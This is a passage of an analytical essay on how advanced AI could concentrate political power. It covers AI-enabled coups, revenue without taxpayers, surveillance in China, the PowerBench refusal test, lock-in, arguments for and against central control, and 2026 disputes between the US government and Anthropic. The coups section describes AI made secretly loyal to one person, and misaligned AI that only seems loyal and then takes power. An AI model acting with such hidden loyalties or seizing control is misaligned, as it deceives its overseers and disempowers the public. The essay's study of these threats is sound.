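| Workers could strike and taxpayers could bargain | A general strike in 1893 won Belgian men over 25 the vote | Produce most of what the economy produces |
| Officials could plot | Insiders removed about 45 per cent of dictators between 1946 and 2008 | Replace senior officials and commanders |
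| Information was poor | Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist | Watch the public and check what officials report |
| Rivals abroad could invade | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from Cambodia's capital in 1979 | Give one state a lead that others cannot close |
| Rulers died | Spain became a democracy within three years of Francisco Franco's death | Extend the ruler's life, or enforce the ruler's wishes afterwards |

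Some of these limits are much closer to disappearing than others. AI can already sort through millions of messages or camera images, but no army has replaced its infantry with machines. A ruler who has such machines will still depend on people to build and repair them until AI can do that too.

### Armies without soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize power by force today has to win over soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys only them. Someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person while they appear to serve the public. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outmatch everyone else.

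Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been rare. It would take AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when they published. The first two dangers also depend on governments or armies giving AI important jobs. The danger remains even if AI is misaligned, because plotters might take power with AI that only seemed loyal and then lose power to it.

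Rulers have tried to escape their dependence on local soldiers before. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world and trained them as slave soldiers called mamluks. They had no family or land in the country, so in theory they were loyal only to their master. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013) that mamluks freed sultans from bargaining with local notables, while European kings had to bargain with the landowners who supplied their troops. But mamluks did not make sultans secure. Rulers in the two regions reigned for about equally long in the eighth century, but European kings later reigned longer. In Egypt, the mamluks took the throne in 1250.

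An obedient AI army would free a ruler from such bargaining and would not revolt, but a misaligned one might, as the mamluks did.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening them, and they cannot threaten software. The paper adds that they would have many more citizens with no job and good reason to be angry. The first point applies only if the state has lost control of its AI. The second is most convincing for a period when AI has replaced many workers but not yet the police, because angry citizens are much less dangerous to a ruler whose police cannot change sides.

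### Revenue without taxpayers

Governments with oil need their taxpayers less, although researchers dispute how much this has helped autocrats stay in power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) expects AI to have a similar but stronger effect. Governments pay for schools and courts partly because educated, secure people produce more to tax. If AI did most of the work, tax would come from the companies that owned it, and schools would no longer pay for themselves. The effect could be stronger than oil's because oil runs out and people have to pump and guard it, while AI could keep improving and do those jobs too.

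Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

A government's source of income does not determine how it treats people. Drago and Laine discuss two examples, the autocracies of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

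The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and drones would end such threats, leaving an autocrat little reason to copy Oman. They are more hopeful about countries like Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and which saved much of the revenue for its citizens.

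Ordinary people could also lose their influence without a coup or a dictator. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that wages make up about 60 per cent of US economic output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Most of the economy therefore depends on people as workers or customers. Companies would replace workers because AI was cheaper, and governments would replace officials because rival states were doing so. AI companies could use their growing profits to lobby against rules protecting human jobs. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain the laws.

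In the milder version, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live. Possibly nobody would be in charge at the end, because a leader who refused to hand decisions to AI would lose to one who handed them over. People would then have lost power without a human takeover or a sudden seizure of power by AI.

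Voters could try to prevent this by taxing AI and sharing out the money while they still had power. History gives some reason to think they would keep their votes for a while. Britain and the United States ended conscription in the 1960s and 1970s without taking the vote from men they no longer needed as soldiers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. But these governments still needed most adults for something, and no democracy has had to survive with citizens it did not need as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

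### Surveillance and protest in China

The best measurements of AI in repression come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Weather that makes protests more likely had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in the technology, so it is less likely that unrest was dying down by itself.

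These data are old and mostly concern facial recognition. Newer AI can also read and summarise what people write, but there do not seem to be comparable measurements of its effect on protest. The count of incidents relies on news reports, so it might miss unrest where officials are good at keeping it out of the news. Surveillance had not made the Chinese public powerless by November 2022, when crowds in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Police traced some of the protesters through their phones, but the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks.

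Fewer protests or arrests would not necessarily mean people were freer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that lasting authoritarian rule combines manipulation with threats against selected people before they act.

Better information could also give a ruler less reason to treat people well. A dictator who can't identify opponents may try to keep everybody content. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that an earlier wave of digital surveillance in China led local governments to arrest more activists, spend more on security, and provide fewer public goods.

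### Whether AI would refuse

Soldiers have sometimes protected the public by disobeying orders, and AI might do the same. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones. Each model received 576 invented requests for help in shifting power and 192 awkward requests that shifted nobody's power, such as requests for dark fiction.

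| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take someone else's power for oneself | 23.6% |
| Awkward request that shifts no power | 20.3% |

The models refused to help someone take power 13.8 per cent of the time when one person would lose it, and 41.3 per cent of the time when a whole society would. Their refusals of the awkward requests did not rise in the same way, so the models seem to respond specifically to the scale of a power grab. They also refused more often when the request came from an AI agent than from a person.

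The models therefore helped with more than half of the attempts to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests named no method, none were explicitly illegal, and campaigning for office also takes power from somebody. But refusal rates for requests to help shift power ranged from 1 to 35 per cent across models, so a would-be dictator could choose the most compliant one.

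The test also covers only a model's first answer, with its reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made refusals less common. A government with its own model could also train it not to refuse. PowerBench is therefore better evidence of the help available to an ordinary user than of what an AI army would do.

### When power becomes permanent

Past dictators ruled only temporarily, so it matters a great deal how long a future one could rule. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and nobody else must be able to meaningfully challenge or reverse the result. Many governments have severely disempowered most of their own subjects,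 but no ruler has met the last condition.

*Lock-in* happens when a distribution of power or a set of values becomes fixed indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that how power and values become locked in could shape the long-term future even if humanity survives. They think lock-in of some kind, or another equally persistent effect, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Lock-in could happen, for example, through an AI that enforces a constitution. Such an AI could store copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed.

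Franco's Spain shows why an AI that stayed loyal to a ruler after his death would be new. Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and had him swear loyalty to the principles of the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the regime, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution. An AI designed to keep that oath might have upheld those principles indefinitely.

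A ruler who is secure for only a few years could still end up in power permanently. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, gives the example of a dictator who is safe for ten years and uses them to find a way to stay for another twenty, during which AI makes the position permanent. An ordinary self-coup could therefore do far more harm if it happened shortly before the arrival of AI that can make a ruler's position permanent.

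Foreign rivals might still bring the ruler down, unless one country got too far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. If two economies grow steadily, with a size of eᵗ at time t, and one is a single unit of time ahead, it always stays e, or about 2.7, times as large as the other. If growth keeps accelerating, so that the size at time t is e to the power t², the ratio becomes

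e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader is then about 20 times as large when t is 1 and 148 times as large when t is 2. The model leaves out ways for the other country to catch up, such as buying or stealing the technology. Military power also depends on more than economic size. North Korea, for example, can deter far richer countries with nuclear weapons.

Permanent rule by AI also requires that developers can give an AI exactly the goals they want and keep those goals stable. They can't yet do this reliably, as OpenAI found with Astra. If they copied an AI whose goals were slightly wrong, every copy would have the same mistake.

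### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

Even a ruler whom nobody could remove might treat people well. In 2026, Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it debated whether this would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts privately for a month, revising them about ten times to answer each other. Both would prefer that nobody built such an AI, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders.

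Herd expects secure power to improve most rulers. He thinks past rulers were cruel mainly because they had to compete for power and wealth, feared what would happen if they lost, and had advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be free of these pressures, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd also thinks most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others. He expects a typical ruler to become a better person if given decades or centuries of safety, an honest AI adviser and critics who could speak freely.

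Herd gives this arrangement a 90 to 99 per cent chance of turning out well and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of turning out very badly, though he stresses that he is very unsure of these numbers. The main danger is a ruler with a strong taste for cruelty or no empathy.

Even if Herd is right, the unlikely outcomes could matter most. If a good outcome loses 10 per cent of the future's possible value and a very bad one, full of suffering, loses 200 per cent, the average loss is 12 per cent with Herd's lowest probability for a very bad outcome and 29 per cent with his highest.

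In reply, cousin_it argues that people usually fare worse when their rulers have more power over them. Leopold, for example, was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. An AI-assisted ruler would not need forced labour but could still harm people, as the early United States did when it took land from Native Americans, whose labour it did not need. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose a religion or ideology on everyone. An honest AI adviser would be little help, because rulers have always preferred people who agree with them and would demand agreement from AI too. If several such rulers competed, the winners would probably be those who spent the least on ordinary people.

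They also disagreed about the alternative of letting many people have powerful AI. Herd fears that somebody would use it to build a terrible weapon or a still more powerful AI. Stopping this would require a defence against every kind of attack, or surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would rule everyone else. But cousin_it expects defenders' AI to improve as well, and considers the danger from all-powerful rulers much more certain than the danger from individuals. As evidence that spreading power helps, cousin_it says that India's famines stopped at independence. Drought still killed people after independence, for instance in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, but no famine in independent India has been nearly as deadly as Bengal's in 1943, which killed some two to three million.

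### Testing the two views against history

Herd is probably right that fear makes rulers worse. Most leaders who lost power by irregular means suffered for it, and Idi Amin's fear of his own army seems to have led him into a war. A ruler who could not lose power would have no such reason to attack anyone.

The evidence on ignorance is less favourable to Herd. He thinks mismanaged famines may have killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes that the figure depends on how we count deaths that rulers did not want but were willing to accept. In one of his examples, a party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed. Ignorance only partly explains China's famine, since deaths peaked well after better information could have saved people. In Ukraine, the state took more grain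 where more Ukrainians lived, so Stalin might have used more accurate information to target them better.

Herd also says that rulers usually inflicted suffering for practical reasons. He thinks Russian nobles, for example, exploited their serfs for income and were seldom sadistic, though he learned about them only by asking AI models. Leopold's abuse of the Congolese for rubber fits this explanation too. He had both more power over them than over Belgians and more to gain from mistreating them, so the comparison between Belgium and the Congo can't settle the debate. The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge are harder for Herd to explain, since they killed people whose work they needed, largely because of what they believed. An honest adviser might have corrected some of those beliefs, but only if the leaders had been willing to listen.

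Rulers have tended to govern worse the longer they stay in office, handing out more favours and providing fewer public goods. Herd could fairly answer that those leaders were never truly secure. But his main claim would then have no direct historical support, since nobody has held the kind of power he has in mind.

The strongest part of his case is that generosity could become very cheap. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income in official aid. If a ruler controlled an economy a thousand times the size of today's and gave away the same share, people would receive more than three times what the whole world now produces. But the ruler would have to care about people at least a little, and choose to spend the money on them. cousin_it fears that the ruler would spend it instead on new creatures designed to be more pleasing.

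Wealth also would not satisfy every desire. A commenter on the debate pointed out that many people who are already safe and comfortable still worry about what others think of them, and Herd agreed that this was a real concern. A ruler who wanted admiration might earn it by treating people well, but could also punish anyone who withheld it.

MacAskill and Assadi see no reason to expect a powerful, immortal dictator to become good. Such a dictator might learn what was right and not care, or avoid arguments that could be uncomfortable. Herd thinks most people would eventually become curious. But a ruler who shut out criticism on the first day, and told the AI never to raise the subject again, might never get the chance to change.

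### Experiments on power and behaviour

In *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), psychologists Jon Maner and Nicole Mead gave people a little power by putting them in charge of small groups. Most leaders acted in the group's interest. But leaders who had a strong desire to dominate and could lose their position withheld useful information and kept skilled members from having influence. This supports Herd's view that insecurity is an important part of the problem.

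Other experiments found that power itself made people more selfish. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), let leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. They did so more often when they had more followers or a wider choice of options. Leaders who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but having more power made them more selfish too.

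In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had students manage workers in a simulated business. Students who could reward and punish the workers thought less of the workers' performance and were less interested in meeting them than students who could only use persuasion. This is close to cousin_it's fear that a ruler would come to see other people as less important.

Power may also bring out existing differences between people. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. If this also holds for rulers, how they use power depends heavily on who gets it, and the people who fight hardest for it may not be representative.

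These experiments involved small stakes and usually lasted about an hour, and some only asked people to remember a time when they had felt powerful. The participants also knew that researchers were watching and that they would soon go back to being ordinary people.

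## Central control of AI as a safeguard and as a danger

Many proposals for preventing an AI takeover would give somebody new powers over everyone else. A government that licenses AI developers can refuse a licence to a critic. Inspectors who track every advanced chip learn what rival companies and states are doing. A single national project to build superintelligence would give the person in charge more power than any past ruler had. Such measures can therefore lower the risk from misaligned AI while raising the risk of a human takeover.

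Suppose again that an AI takeover would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value and a human takeover 40 per cent, both permanently. Cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a human takeover by less than 2.25 points. Some measures avoid this trade-off. Tests that detect a model's hidden aims, for example, could catch both a misaligned AI and one that a developer has made secretly loyal to one person.

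### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential argument for central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

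Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, and no world body can reliably solve the gravest problems between states. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

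Even a tiny minority could be dangerous. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The danger could also come from governments, if a weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such an advantage.

Secrecy and limits on materials would work against only some of these dangers. Bostrom argues that the general solution is extremely effective policing combined with global governance strong enough to bind every state. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI flags suspicious behaviour to officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

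Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such a system should be built. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. Building the system but keeping it on standby would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But waiting to build it is also risky, because the work would take years and there might be only days of warning before a new danger.

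History adds to the worry about standby powers. El Salvador's legislature declared a state of emergency in 2022 after three days of killings, and was still renewing it years later.

### Yudkowsky's defence of predictable force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants central control of one technology, AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that all law rests on violence, but distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. When a state monopoly on violence works, violence has only a few possible sources, and people can learn their rules. He admits that the rules may still be unjust. For example, a peasant may know exactly how to stay safe and still have to hand over two-thirds of the harvest.

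He proposes a treaty to gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where they would run only under international supervision. The treaty would have to cover the whole world, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere else. Stopping one company or 5 per cent of research would only delay the danger slightly. If diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even in nuclear-armed North Korea. He wants them to say so plainly in advance, because wars have started when one side misjudged what the other would do. He opposes attacks by individuals, arguing that they could not stop AI development and would discredit the people trying to ban it.

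Yudkowsky answers the objection that such a ban would need a worldwide tyranny by arguing that nuclear non-proliferation did not need one. Almost nobody has to obey a nuclear inspector in daily life. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

This is a good precedent, but AI chips may be harder to control than uranium. They have many more everyday uses, and their largest seller, Nvidia, is one of the world's most valuable companies. If researchers learned to build dangerous AI with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers, and the treaty would begin to need the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

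A body that only enforces a ban is also less dangerous than one that builds superintelligence for itself. Its inspectors could abuse their power to shut down data centres, but they would have no superintelligence to replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey them.

The plan still depends on states using force predictably. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that states that avoid accountability often use force capriciously. Stalin's police shot most of the party's own Central Committee, and it is hard to see what rule its members could have learned to stay safe. Yudkowsky says he is describing a state that functions well, so his argument is weakest for the worst governments.

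### The case for spreading AI

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that technology is making size a greater advantage. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead grows. In the past, large organisations were hard to coordinate, and their knowledge spread as workers changed jobs and rivals copied products. Automation now lets a few people run a huge operation, and customers can use proprietary software without learning how to make it.

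Buterin therefore wants governments to make technology spread. The European Union already requires phone makers to use a common charging socket, and some governments ban contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor. He suggests higher taxes on products whose makers keep more of the technology to themselves. Developers could also build tools that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, such as alternative apps for a social network. Because spreading technology would also spread the ability to do harm, he wants much more investment in defences that everyone can use, for example against pandemics and hacking.

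Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, makes a more political argument in *All Watched Over* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He holds that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", not even a well-meaning AI. He expects systems to keep growing larger and more expensive, so power may concentrate in a few hands unless people deliberately prevent it. He attributes the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents have been exceptionally good or intelligent.

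Barak warns that governments have long used threats, including real ones, to take away freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was tracking real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. Both are good examples of overreaction, but neither spies nor terrorists could have killed everyone. The examples also leave out times when governments did too little. Barak supports safeguards based on evidence but says little about how to distribute a technology that only a few organisations can afford to build.

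### How many holders would be safest

The main objection to spreading very powerful AI is that each new holder might cause a disaster, such as by building a terrible weapon or losing control of its AI. A simple model shows how to weigh this danger against the risk of tyranny.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance of being willing to impose a permanent dictatorship, which is possible only if all holders agree. If *n* holders act independently, the chance of dictatorship is 0.2ⁿ and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

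| Holders | Dictatorship | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if defences cut each holder's chance to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 63% | 1% |

The combined risk is lowest with about three holders if defences don't improve, and with six if they do. With better defences, even a hundred holders are far safer than one. Buterin's case therefore depends on investment in defence, because spreading the technology widely is very dangerous if attackers keep a large advantage.

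The model probably underestimates the risk from small groups. Three companies in one country might all obey the same president, so their decisions would not be independent. Rivals might also race one another and neglect safety, which would raise each holder's chance of a catastrophe. And if one holder got far enough ahead, it would not need the others' agreement.

### The US government and Anthropic in 2026

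Two disputes in 2026 are early evidence of how a government treats a company whose AI it considers important. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Rulers have usually needed many informers for mass surveillance and many soldiers for war.

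Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, claimed in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and accused the company of becoming more hostile in the press. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a company may refuse the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

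On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it.

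In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. Hegseth's formal designation was dated the day before Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The court found that email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

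In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers risks from "any person". The majority also concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

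Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The other dispute was about who could use Anthropic's newest models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic abruptly disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after an export-control order on 12 June. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* links the government's scrutiny to fears that Chinese or Russian military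 and intelligence bodies could exploit such models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

However, Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

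Neither episode fits Yudkowsky's ideal of predictable force well. Hegseth did warn Anthropic, but the district court found that his ban on all dealings with contractors went beyond what the law allowed. There was also some restraint, since one court ruled against the president and the export controls lasted less than three weeks. One government's treatment of one company cannot show how an international body would behave, but it suggests that officials with broad security powers may use them in disputes for which lawmakers did not design them. The department's complaint is also partly fair, because voters did not choose Amodei either.

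### Designs in between

One compromise is to keep several AI companies in business so that none of them can dictate terms to everybody. But this also lets a government replace a company that refuses a request. Hegseth could do without Anthropic partly because he had other suppliers.

Another approach is to control only the most dangerous activities. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. He also describes surveillance systems that work only when several independent parties give permission, and that show officials only the information they need. AI developers could protect their most powerful models in a similar way.

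Several countries could also share control of one project. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes modelling this on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes, enough to block important decisions, but it could pass them only with the support of members holding at least another 12.5 per cent. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

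Such rules worked for satellites, but a shared superintelligence would be far more tempting to seize. The country that hosted the data centres could send in soldiers and ignore the other members' votes. Like the vote that Nicholas II granted Russians, the other members' rights would be secure only if the people who held them could defend them. The members could do this, for example, by holding keys that the AI needed to run.

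Developers can also train AI to refuse to help with power grabs. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company reasons that such attempts have historically needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might. To judge legitimacy, it asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by fair means such as elections, whether courts and the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

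An AI that judges which rulers are legitimate could be dangerous if its judgement were bad. Anthropic tries to limit this danger by letting Claude decline to take part while asking it not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude's constitution covers only Claude models for general use, and the Department of War used special versions. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a term in a contract, and the company could not see whether the department obeyed it.

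A refusal trained into the model would be harder to ignore than a contract, but the developer might lose the government's business. According to Mondaq, the appeals court's majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even though the company could not access the model afterwards. If that ruling stands, the US government may be able to exclude an AI from military supply chains because its maker trained it to refuse some orders.
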